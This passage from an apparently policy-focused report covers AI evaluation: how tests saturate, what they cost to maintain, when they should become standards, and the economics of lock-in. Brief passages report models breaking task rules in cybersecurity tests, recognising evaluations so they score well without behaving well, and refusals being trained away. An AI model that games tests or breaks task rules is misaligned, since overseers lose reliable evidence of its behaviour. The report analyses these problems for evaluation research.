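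METR mostly agrees about the imprecision. In a METR (2026) note, one of the measure's main authors admits having no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The author stands by the long-run trend, and warns that horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

Witkin's complaint that the tasks are unrealistic is harder to answer. In the original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, the half most like real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with records of AI use inside companies. He estimates that AI completes real research tasks 80% of the time only if they take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections based on METR's chart were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

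Those projections infer horizons from a general index of AI capability, so Naam is not comparing two direct measurements. METR's human times are also for people new to the code, and he accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster. The gap is smaller at the 50% level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for its agents on tasks of two to four hours, while METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from eight months earlier.

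Naam is right that a 12-hour horizon does not mean anyone can hand a model 12 hours of real work. But company records can't replace a benchmark, because outsiders cannot repeat the measurement and, as OpenAI itself warns, staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve. METR's tests remain good evidence that AI is improving fast at well-defined software work, but they are weak evidence of how much work a particular model can take over.

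### How tests wear out

The useful life of an evaluation is the period in which it still separates stronger from weaker, or safer from less safe, systems. It can be short. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected set, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

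METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new version "nearly saturated". Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's margin of error for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The analysis becomes fragile too. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its model in March, recent horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier ones moved less.

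In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. These should stay useful for longer, but METR needs experts to mark much of the open-ended work. The best score on GDPx is only 12%, but its makers still plan to refresh it every three to six months.

All of these are mainly capability tests, which become less useful because models improve. Tests of safeguards and of behaviour become outdated for other reasons, and there is much less data on how quickly this happens.

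A safeguard test is a set of attempts to get past a model's protections. According to the AI Security Institute, one benefit of outside testing is that developers can fix the specific weaknesses that testers find. After those fixes, the same attacks will fail even if a slightly different one would work, so the same set of attacks may be useful for only one round of testing. A passing result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because attackers find new methods.

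Behaviour tests don't necessarily become less useful as models become more capable. In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one rule of the task in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. The test can therefore barely distinguish between models now, but it will become more useful if some of them start to behave better. If a developer trains a model on the test, or the model learns to recognise it, the model could score well without behaving well elsewhere, and evaluators might not notice that the test was no longer valid. Safeguard tests fail more visibly, because a successful new attack reveals a weakness they missed.

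### The cost of keeping tests current

A funder can estimate the labour that a test requires, averaged over its life, with a simple sum:

monthly labour = build effort / useful life + maintenance

Suppose a test takes 24 person-months to build and half a person-month each month to maintain. If it lasts a year, it requires an average of 24/12 + 0.5, or 2.5, person-months of work per month. If it lasts six months, the average rises to 4.5. These inputs are illustrative, as are the eight tests in the table.

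| Useful life | Monthly labour per test | Full-time staff for eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.5 person-months | 12 |
| 12 months | 2.5 person-months | 20 |
| 6 months | 4.5 person-months | 36 |
| 3 months | 8.5 person-months | 68 |

If an evaluation's useful life falls from a year to six months, the funder needs 16 more people to cover the same eight risks. The total of 36 would be about the size of METR's entire staff this autumn. If a foundation budgets only for the first build, its tests will expire within a year, and it will still have to pay most of the cost of staying current.

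The sum leaves out computing and payments to human test-takers. It also assumes that a test is new on the day the team finishes it, but four people would need six months for a 24-person-month build, and models keep improving during that time. METR tries to allow for this by writing tasks that it expects models to manage in one to two years' time.

Halving the work needed for each replacement saves as much labor as doubling a test's useful life. If a new version took 12 person-months instead of 24, a test replaced every six months would need 2.5 person-months of work a month, and eight such tests would need 20 people instead of 36. How much a funder can save this way depends on what the team can reuse from the old version.

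### What is left when a test expires

Software usually lasts longest when many groups share it. METR used Vivaria for a little over two years before moving to Inspect, which the Institute maintains and other evaluators were already using. A funder would probably do better to pay for improvements to Inspect than for another in-house system.

Secure facilities also outlast the tests that run in them. The AI Security Institute limits access by role, gives companies and testing exercises code names, and has specialists try to break into its systems. A new cyber test can use these protections from its first day, though the facilities also need upkeep.

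An evaluation's methods can still be used after all its tasks are replaced. METR has kept its way of comparing models with people while moving on from its original set of tasks, and the AI Security Institute can keep deciding on its analysis before it gets access to a model. Some old tasks remain useful too, because they link new results to earlier ones. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for version 1.1 of its task set, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Without the tasks that both versions shared, it would have been much harder to separate improvement in the models from changes in the test.

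The staff's experience is probably worth the most and is the easiest to lose. People who have built one test know which instructions confuse programmers, where models find loopholes and how long the checking takes. If a funder pays for a single suite and then stops, most of that knowledge leaves with the team, and the next team will have to learn it again.

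## When a test is ready to become a standard

A written standard can preserve some of what a team has learned after the team breaks up, because other people can run the test the same way, but it preserves the team's mistakes just as well. Standardisation is premature when there isn't yet good evidence that the method measures what it is supposed to measure.

In other technologies, people agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that in AI the tests came first, and that companies now present them as if they had the authority of standards. A company can write its own safety test, pass it, and sound as though it had met a requirement set by someone else.

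### What each step should require

A test normally begins as one team's research method. Other teams start using it, evaluators agree on how to run it well, a recognised body publishes a standard, and a law may then require it. At each step more people rely on the test and fewer are free to ignore it, so each step should require stronger evidence for it.

Before other teams adopt a test, its makers should have evidence of construct validity. For the foundation's network test, they could check whether models that break into the stand-in network also do well against a realistic copy of a company's systems that specialists are defending. If the two sets of scores are barely correlated, the test may still be useful for research, but nobody should treat it as a measure of hacking ability.

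Separate laboratories should be able to repeat a test before evaluators recommend it as good practice. METR found with o3 that a model's score can change when only the software that runs the tasks changes. Results can vary even within one setup. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which ten runs of the same science benchmark gave noisy results.

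A formal standard should also have known error rates, both for missing dangerous models and for flagging safe ones. Chance alone causes some errors. Suppose a standard treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds at half or more of 100 independent tasks, with one attempt at each. A model whose true success rate is 55% would be missed about 13% of the time. With 400 tasks, it would be missed about 2% of the time.

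If a law is going to depend on a test's result, the test also has to resist gaming, because companies will have money at stake. A regulator could check this by paying a capable team to raise a model's score without making the model better at the activity the test is meant to measure. If the team succeeds within a month, the regulator should expect companies to do the same.

The field has not followed this order. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, called for a "science of evals" because it thought evaluation was too immature to support high-stakes decisions. It cited research in which small changes to prompt format moved some models' scores by up to 76 percentage points. It also described how Google claimed a record on MMLU for Gemini Ultra with a new prompting method, although OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher when both models used an older one. Days later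 Microsoft narrowly beat the record with another method. Apollo compared the field to aviation, which took about half a century to go from its first pioneers to detailed rules backed by statistics.

Some researchers replied that moderate extra training on similar questions would remove much of this sensitivity to prompts. They may be right about capability tests, but outside evaluators often cannot train the model they are testing.

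Legislators began requiring evaluations years ahead of detailed standards. The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but Paskov and colleagues noted that November that no standards existed for doing so. In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice with some general requirements, and in 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued draft guidance on automated benchmarks. Evaluators have therefore made progress on shared good practice since Apollo's appeal, mostly for the simpler tests.

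### The case for standardising early

Without a common method, people compare scores that were measured in different ways. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, then used all 500 for Claude 4 and removed one of the model's tools. For later models it reported averages over 5 attempts, then 25, then 5 again. OpenAI used 477 problems. The number of attempts mainly affects precision, but leaving out problems can change the score. A model that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 problems could score anywhere from 76% to 81% on the full set, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two close competitors.

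A shared method would also save work. Under the AI Act, the developer, the EU's AI Office and independent experts acting for that office may all evaluate the same model. If each builds its own software and procedures, scarce engineers will do much the same work three times.

Lawmakers benefit too, because they can refer to a standard instead of writing technical details into a law that is slow to amend. Developers can plan for a clear target before they train a model. Careful developers gain the most, because rivals can no longer look equally safe by picking an easier test.

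Crash testing is an encouraging precedent. Euro NCAP has published independent safety ratings for new cars since 1997. Car companies first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has also changed its tests repeatedly and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable, so a test method can still be revised after it becomes a standard.

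The comparison is weaker on incentives. Car buyers care about crash ratings because they will be in the car. A business that buys an AI model usually doesn't suffer if a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, so it has less reason to pay extra for a safer one. Voluntary ratings may therefore work well for reliability, which customers notice, but badly for misuse. Engineers also understand car crashes much better than anyone understands how an AI system might cause a catastrophe.

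To get the benefits of early standards without freezing the methods, Paskov and colleagues proposed an EU task force of independent experts that would update evaluation standards about once a year, or sooner if someone raised a justified alarm. It would also approve outside evaluators, audit their results, and say where standards would not improve safety. The experts could sit within the AI Act's scientific panel, which excludes people from industry, or its advisory forum, which allows them. The panel would be more independent, but the forum could more easily reach people who know how the newest models work.

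A yearly update seems reasonable for rules on sample sizes or record-keeping, but it would be too slow for the tasks themselves, which models can outgrow within months. The proposal is a working paper without formal peer review. It lists several ways the task force could fail: it might not match industry salaries, its procedures might be slow, and extra paperwork might keep new evaluators out when talent is already scarce. Writing standards takes time from experienced people who also build tests and supervise juniors.

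### Measuring the wrong thing

The easiest tests to standardise are those already in wide use, but they may have little to do with the risks that worry regulators. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how far popular benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. They reviewed public documents from five large AI developers and chose five widely used benchmarks, leaving out those that only test coding or mathematics. They then added a newer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

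Researchers labelled 597 of the questions by hand, recording which of the Code's 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies each one tested. They tested three language models against these labels and used the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the whole collection. Its agreement with the researchers was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

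| What the questions test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions, on average |
| Unreliable performance | 31.2%, on average |
| Offensive hacking | 31 questions in total |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 questions in total |
| Evading human oversight | none |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | none |
| Automated AI research | none |

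The percentages overlap because one question can test several things. Even the large numbers overstate what the benchmarks test. Most of the questions about making things up come from MMLU, and Prandi and colleagues counted them because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Their 813 questions on conflict with human values mostly ask about ethical theories, as a philosophy exam would.

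The study supports a narrower conclusion than its zeros suggest because it leaves out the specialised and often confidential tests that METR and Apollo run. It also omits SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to its own survey. The check on the classifier is weak for rare topics. With 31 hacking questions in nearly 195,000, a sample of 597 would most likely contain none, so good overall agreement is little evidence that Gemini didn't overlook any.

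Still, missing a handful would not change the overall finding for these six benchmarks. If the EU had made them its standard in 2025, developers would have spent most of their effort showing that their models know facts and very little testing whether the models can break into computer networks.

### False assurance and teaching to the test

A test can measure the right thing and still mislead people about what a pass means. Suppose a standard hacking test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 10 models in 100 are dangerous, 83 pass, and 2 of those are dangerous. If 50 in 100 are dangerous, 55 pass, and 10 of those are dangerous. The chance that a passing model is dangerous rises from about 2% to 18%, although the test's error rates haven't changed. These rates are invented, but a pass will generally become less reassuring as dangerous abilities become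 more common.

The test's conditions also matter. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with requests for harmful material. As Paskov and colleagues point out, anyone who downloads the model can cheaply train away its refusals, so a good result is little evidence of what the model could help a criminal do. A standard that accepted such a test would mislead the public about the model's risks, even though the score was accurate.

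Once passing a test is valuable, developers will also work to pass it, and they may not even need to train on it. Prandi and colleagues cite research in which models' general ability explained much of the variation in scores on supposed safety benchmarks. A company could meet a standard based on such a benchmark by building a more capable model, then present the higher score as progress on safety.

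Companies can also game tests when there is no standard, by choosing whichever test makes their model look best. A common standard removes that choice but gives every company the same test to train for. Keeping the questions secret and replacing them often helps, but someone has to pay for that work. Evaluators who do compliance work have less time to invent better tests, and firms that have built their compliance around a standard may resist replacing it.

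### What the International Network has agreed

The nearest thing to an international agreement on evaluation methods is *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published after a 2025 meeting in San Diego. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the EU. Its members agreed that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and report uncertainty. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, or on how much to disclose when details could help someone misuse a model.

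In July 2026 the members turned some of this into detailed guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* on automated evaluations of language models. They recommend that evaluators:

- define the property they want to measure, and justify the choice of test, before they start;
- check automatic marking against human judgement on a representative sample;
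- keep full records of the model's answers, the settings and the version of the test;
- read transcripts for cheating, refusals and signs that the model knows it is being tested.

The Network also recommends splitting a benchmark into three parts. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their prompts on 70–80% of the rest, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. The split makes the results of small tests less reliable. If a team with 100 tasks keeps 25 for the final result, a model with a true success rate of 55% would score below a 50% limit about 31% of the time, compared with 13% if the team used all 100. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions matters more. A team will probably need a different approach if each task takes an expert weeks to write.

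The guidance is for people who run existing tests, so it does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, trials with human users, and most of what is special about testing AI agents. The foundation's network test would use an agent in a simulated network, so the general advice would help but would not cover the hardest parts. The Network also does not say what an evaluator with little money should do first, a question that matters most to small assessors.

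The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass marks or penalties. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring evidence that an evaluation's results are sound within the test, that they carry over to real conditions, and that others can reproduce them. But these requirements are broad enough that two companies could meet them with quite different methods.

### Whether evaluations restrain companies

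Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, think evaluations do harm even when the methods are sound. AI companies control access to their models, so evaluators who criticise them risk losing it. Evaluators and companies also hire from each other. The companies get free testing and a reputation for openness, while the public has to prove that a model is dangerous before anyone stops it. These campaigners would put the burden of proof on the developer and spend the money campaigning for laws.

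Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, is more sympathetic to evaluations but worries that people will get used to ignoring them. He wrote when OpenAI's o1 was new and, by his account, no country required a model to pass a particular test before release. Evaluators would publish an alarming result, the company would release the model anyway, and nothing terrible would happen. Opponents of regulation could later use that history to dismiss a warning that deserved attention. He also expects disputes over what results mean, because one side will see a dangerous ability and the other will see a model that did what its testers asked.

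Defenders of evaluations reply that lawmakers find it easier to require something that already exists. If competent evaluators and working tests are available, a law only has to make their use compulsory. Without them, legislators would have to give a new agency broad powers and trust it to invent the methods, which takes more political will. Defenders also credit evaluators with helping to pass some of the recent laws on advanced AI, though this is their impression and they offer no evidence of how any legislator decided.

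The reply explains convincingly what a law needs to work, but it doesn't show that evaluations make a law more likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation in favour of more technical research. The immaturity of testing can therefore be a reason to fund evaluators or an excuse to delay the rules that would give their work any force.

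Leicht's remedy would help with both problems. He wants each set of results to come with a recommendation, from "don't release" to "release without limits", and a statement of whether the concern is about this model or about where the technology is heading. A separate body could write the recommendation if evaluators thought it was outside their role. A funder can apply the idea now by asking grantees to publish, before testing, what they would recommend at different scores. The company could still ignore the advice, but others would see that it had.

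### Reporting, process and pass marks

People who disagree about whether AI is ready for standards often have different kinds in mind, and these need very different amounts of evidence.

| Standard for | What it fixes | What people need to know first | How a company could comply and still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | What evaluators disclose | What readers need to judge a test | Fully describe a poor test |
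| Process | How evaluators run a test | Which steps affect the result | Carefully run an irrelevant test |
| Pass marks | Which score permits or blocks a decision | The error rates and the acceptable risk | Train the model for the test |

Reporting standards can sensibly come first, because they don't require agreement on the best way to test a model. AEF-1 already asks assessors to disclose their access and any limits on publication. Good reports also supply evidence for later standards, since outsiders can't work out a test's error rates unless evaluators say how they ran it. The main difficulty is that a full account of a bioweapons test could itself be dangerous. Evaluators could give a regulator the complete version and publish a shorter one.

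Process standards can follow where evaluators already agree, currently mostly on automated question-and-answer tests. The Network's guidance would be a reasonable first draft. For tests of agents and safeguards, good practice that evaluators can revise quickly is probably better than a standard.

Pass marks should be set last. Setting them takes more than technical evidence, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Abdu and Jacobs argue that such decisions call for public deliberation and for experts in the relevant harms as well as in AI. They want standards to come before evaluations, which is compatible with setting pass marks late if governments agree early on which harms to prevent and leave the choice of test open.

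Waiting for perfect pass marks would also be a mistake, because companies are releasing models now. A provisional limit can be useful if crossing it leads to closer examination and staying below it doesn't certify the model as safe. The AI Security Institute already works roughly this way when its staff probe a model by hand after a jump in automated results. A false alarm then takes a few weeks of expert time. The test can still miss dangers, but nobody has told the public that the model is safe.

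For the foundation's network test, the next grant should probably pay a second team to run the finished test on the same models and publish its results, whether or not they agree with the first team's. If the two teams get very different scores, it is much better to find out before companies start to rely on the test.

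## Why an early standard can be hard to replace

If the second team finds a serious fault only after companies have begun to rely on the network test, everyone may keep using the test even though they agree it is bad. Economists call this lock-in. Users keep an inferior method because each would be worse off switching alone. Economists have argued for forty years about how often this happens, and their usual example is the typewriter keyboard.

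### The keyboard story

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the QWERTY keyboard came about and spread. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its type bars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so he spent years rearranging the letters to reduce the clashes. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. During that decade other machines avoided the jamming, and some used a keyboard called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

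David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which people learned on QWERTY from the start. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

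Chance can decide this kind of contest, as Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed with a simple model. People choose one after another between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains from each earlier user of the technology they choose. Suppose *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B. Someone who prefers A by an amount *d*, and gains *r* from each earlier user, will still choose B if

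*b* − *a* > *d* / *r*

If *d* is 6 and *r* is 2, then once B leads by four users, everyone who arrives afterward chooses it. An early run of people who like B can create that lead. The winner depends on the order in which people happen to arrive, and it may be the worse technology.

### Why nobody moves first

A few AI developers could get stuck in the same way. Suppose five developers all use standard A, and each gains 2 from every other developer on the same standard because customers and regulators can compare their results. Standard B is better by 5 for each developer, but the work of switching subtracts 1. A developer that switches alone gains 5 but loses 8 in comparability and 1 in switching, which leaves it 4 worse off, so none of them switches. If all five switched together, each would keep the 8 and be 4 better off.

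The balance changes quickly once a few have moved:

| Developers already on B | Value to the next one of staying on A | Value of moving to B, after switching costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 |

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, warned that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily shift a locked-in choice. In this example, offering 3 to every developer that switches would move nobody, because the first to switch would still lose. A funder would do better to pay one developer slightly more than 4 to switch and a second a token amount. The third would then gain by switching without payment, as would the last two.

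Even that may be unnecessary. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get trapped in an inferior standard. A developer that was certain the others would follow would move first without being paid, since it would end up 4 better off. The trap appears when firms are unsure of one another's preferences. One of the five developers might privately prefer A because its models score well on it, and the others may not know which developer that is. A funder could therefore start, at very little cost, by getting the developers to say publicly what they would do if the others moved.

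Developers can also run both tests instead of choosing one. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe four ways users can get compatible products in *Four Paths to Compatibility*: they can choose separately, negotiate in a standards body, follow a leader, or use converters or several systems at once. A developer that runs both tests keeps the comparability of A and gets the better information from B, so it gains as long as the second test costs less than 5. That is realistic if the second test is automated, because the main extra cost is computing. A second test that required weeks of probing by outside experts would be much more expensive.

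### What is wrong with the QWERTY evidence

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) are the best-known critics of the keyboard story. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its usual rival, the layout August Dvorak patented in 1932. The evidence for Dvorak's keyboard relies heavily on a wartime US Navy study, which David also cited. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an account sympathetic to the layout, 14 typists needed an average of 52 hours of training to regain their old speed, and finished the study 74% faster than on QWERTY. Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiments himself. A US government study in 1956 found that QWERTY typists were about as fast as Dvorak typists or faster, and later ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage at roughly 2% to 6%.

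Whether users are trapped by a standard depends on how much better the alternative is. A typist who loses 52 hours to retraining and then works 74% faster makes up the time in about 70 hours of typing, which roughly matches the ten days David reported. With a 5% advantage, it would take about 1,040 hours, or half a year of full-time typing. Most people who stay with QWERTY may be right that changing is not worth the trouble. Kay (2013) goes further in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

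Video recorders are even weaker evidence for lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, show that Sony's Betamax had almost the whole American market for nearly two years. When RCA began selling VHS machines there in 1977, they could record for four hours and Betamax for two. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Buyers abandoned the early leader for a rival that did what they wanted, although people often say that Betamax was better and lost by bad luck.

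Laboratory evidence points the same way. Hossain and Morgan had people choose repeatedly between competing platforms, sometimes giving the inferior one a substantial head start. Their subjects never got stuck on it in sixty rounds of competition, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). This is good evidence that people can coordinate when they see the benefits clearly, but weaker evidence about organisations that would have to undo years of training and signed contracts.

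Liebowitz and Margolis also object to treating every lasting choice as a mistake. A standard may last because it is as good as the alternatives, or it may look bad only because of facts nobody knew when people adopted it. They count it as a failure only if people knew of a better choice and had a practical way to reach it. By that definition, an AI standard that everyone chose in good faith and later found to be unsound would be a case of bad luck rather than inefficiency. A funder should still care about that case, because funding research can change what people know before they choose.

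They are optimistic mainly because whoever owns a better technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. This is much less likely to work for AI safety tests. The Inspect testing software is free, and nobody makes a lot of money if evaluators replace one published test with another. Much of the benefit of a better test also goes to people an AI system might harm, and they don't choose the test.

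The critics' evidence mostly concerns markets. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, say that less is known about lock-in outside them, and that in law the influence of the past may seem self-evident because courts follow precedent. The keyboard is weak evidence that bad standards often survive, but the mechanism David and Arthur described is still possible. It is most worrying where users can't choose freely or where nobody profits from organising a change.

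### Where AI evaluation could get stuck

Evaluators frequently replace sets of tasks, partly because new models make old tests useless. In the example with five developers, once B is better by more than 9, each developer gains by switching to it even if no one else does. Developers will soon reach that point with a capability test that every new model passes, because its results are no longer very informative. Lock-in is a bigger risk for tests whose faults are hard to see, such as a behaviour test that models have learned to recognise, and for the rules and measures that outlast particular tasks.

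One reason to keep an old test is that it lets evaluators compare models over time. A company that has tested five generations of models in the same way can show a trend, and it loses that trend if it changes the test. The loss can be permanent if companies have withdrawn the old models, as METR found. Evaluators can reduce the loss by running both versions of the test on the same current models before they stop using the old version.

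Contracts make it harder for everyone to switch to a new standard at the same time. Suppose a bank requires its AI supplier to pass version 2 of a hacking test, and an insurer uses the same version to set a premium. If evaluators publish version 3, the supplier still has to run version 2 until both agreements end, probably on different dates. Other suppliers' contracts end on other dates, so there may be no month in which all of them are free to switch, even if they all want to.

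A standard is even harder to replace once a law refers to it, because a developer that switches early to a better test could break the law. Naming a particular edition gives companies certainty, but they have to keep following that edition until someone amends the law. Referring to "the current edition" avoids this delay, but it lets whoever writes the standard change companies' legal duties without a vote, which legislators may reasonably refuse to accept.

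Staff trained in one method are the closest equivalent of David's typists. METR's move to Inspect suggests that experienced engineers can change tools without much difficulty. Changing is probably harder for an assessor who has learned to follow one checklist and has never built a test. A training programme that teaches only the official method will produce people who want to keep it. A funder who pays for training in a new standard should therefore also pay for trainees to find faults in that standard.

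### What it is worth to wait

Lock-in seems to be a reason to wait for better evidence, but waiting has a cost too. Suppose a proposed standard has a 50% chance of being sound. Over the next five years it would bring benefits worth 10 a year if it is sound and do harm worth 4 a year if it isn't. A year of research would settle which it is. Leaving aside the cost of the research, four policies have these values:

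| Policy | If sound | If unsound | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt permanently now | 50 | −20 | 15 |
| Research for a year, then adopt only if sound | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Adopt now, research for a year, then withdraw if unsound | 50 | −4 | 23 |
| Wait a year without research, then adopt | 40 | −16 | 12 |

Waiting without research is the worst choice, because it gives up a year of possible benefit and doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Anyone who argues for delay should therefore be able to name the team that will do the research in the meantime and the budget that will pay for it.

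Adopting a standard early is best if withdrawing it is easy, but the research is still worth funding. Its results raise the value of adopting now from 15 to 23, so a funder could spend up to 8 on it. If adoption is irreversible, the research is worth only 5, the difference in value between adopting without the results and waiting for them.

The example assumes that people will drop an unsound standard after a year. If the chance that they do is *q*, and otherwise they keep it for all five years, early adoption is worth 15 + 8*q*. That beats waiting for the research only if *q* is above 62.5%. Withdrawal may also cost something, since companies have to change contracts and retrain staff. If it costs more than 6, waiting is better even if an unsound standard is certain to be dropped.

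The choice between adopting a standard now and waiting also depends heavily on how much harm an unsound standard does in its first year. If the harm were 20 a year instead of 4, adopting now and withdrawing later would be worth 15, while waiting for the research would still be worth 20. An unsound reporting format mostly wastes time, so evaluators can reasonably try it early. But an unsound pass mark could lead a company to release a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, and withdrawing the standard later wouldn't undo that harm.

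### Getting in before a weaker standard

Some people who want strict safety standards argue instead that if early standards are hard to replace, careful evaluators should publish theirs before someone else publishes a worse one. For example, a consulting firm with experience in other industries might persuade AI companies to adopt tests that mostly cover privacy and reliability. If another group later proposed tests for catastrophic risks, the companies could reply that they had only just dealt with evaluations and had other priorities.

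The numbers above give this argument some support. Suppose a rival standard worth nothing might become permanently established during the year of research. If the chance of that is more than 25%, waiting is worth less than 15, and even permanent adoption now would be better. A funder would need some evidence for a figure that high, such as a rival draft close to publication or a law about to name a rival standard. Without such evidence, the argument that "someone worse will get there first" could justify rushing almost any standard.

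Being first also gives a standard less protection than the argument assumes. Sony was first and lost its market within a few years. Developers may also prefer a weaker test because it is cheaper to run and easier to pass, whereas the switching example assumed they wanted the better standard. With the same numbers, a developer acting alone would keep a strict standard that came first until a lenient one was worth 9 more to it. But if the five developers agreed to switch together, an advantage of just over 1 would be enough. Five companies can talk to each other easily, so even an early strict standard would need buyers or regulators who insist on it.

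A weaker standard doesn't necessarily exclude a stronger one. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017), a study of competing standards, notes that incompatible standards can be useful when users want different things. They do more harm when users have similar needs, gain a lot from sharing a standard and cannot easily connect the rival systems later. A privacy test and a hacking test can coexist because they serve different purposes. Two hacking tests would be more harmful, since each company could report whichever made its model look safer.

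There is therefore a good case for the early introduction of reporting rules such as AEF-1 and of provisional guidance that evaluators can easily withdraw. The case for setting pass marks early is weak, because a company that has passed will have a strong interest in keeping the mark unchanged.

### Keeping a standard replaceable

Expiry dates deal most directly with the problem that nobody wants to move first. If standard A ends for everyone on the same day, no developer has to leave it alone and lose comparability with the others. Expiry dates also shift the burden of proof to the standard's supporters, who have to show that it deserves to continue.

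But an expiry date can also remove a good standard. If the standard in the example lapsed after one year and nobody had done the research, it would be worth only 3, compared with 15 for permanent adoption. The people in charge would probably renew it automatically to avoid a gap, and the date would then achieve nothing. An expiry date is useful when it comes with money for the research and enough time to prepare a replacement.

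Scheduled reviews are gentler, since the standard continues unless someone decides to change it. Suppose people adopt the standard now and withdraw it at the first review if research has shown it to be unsound. The policy is worth 23 if that review comes after one year, 21 after two years, and 19 after three. The three-year figure is lower than the value of waiting a year for the research before adopting, so on these numbers a review every three years would be too slow for fast-moving tests. Reviewers also need to decide in advance what evidence would make them withdraw the standard. Otherwise the companies that have invested in it can argue that any bad result is a minor problem.

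Every standard should have version numbers, which are easy to add. They stop people from comparing scores from different tests, and they let a contract refer to "the current version" if both sides agree. But they don't make anyone upgrade, and a company can keep advertising its score on an old version. The standard's publisher can discourage this by announcing when it will stop supporting each version and by running old and new versions side by side until then.

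Keeping technical guidance outside statute probably helps most where governments are involved. A law can require developers to test for dangerous hacking ability and leave an agency to maintain a list of acceptable methods. If the foundation's network test proved unsound, the agency could remove it without waiting for the legislature. However, companies would be less certain about what they will have to do next year, and an agency under pressure could weaken the list as quickly as it could improve it. Legislators could guard against weakening by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for every change and to get outside review before it accepts an easier test.

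It would be sensible to issue the network test as provisional guidance, with a version number and a review after a year. The grant should set aside money for the second team's research from the start, because the foundation may find it much harder to raise once companies are using the test and nobody wants to hear that it doesn't work.

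## Audit requirements and the supply of qualified auditors

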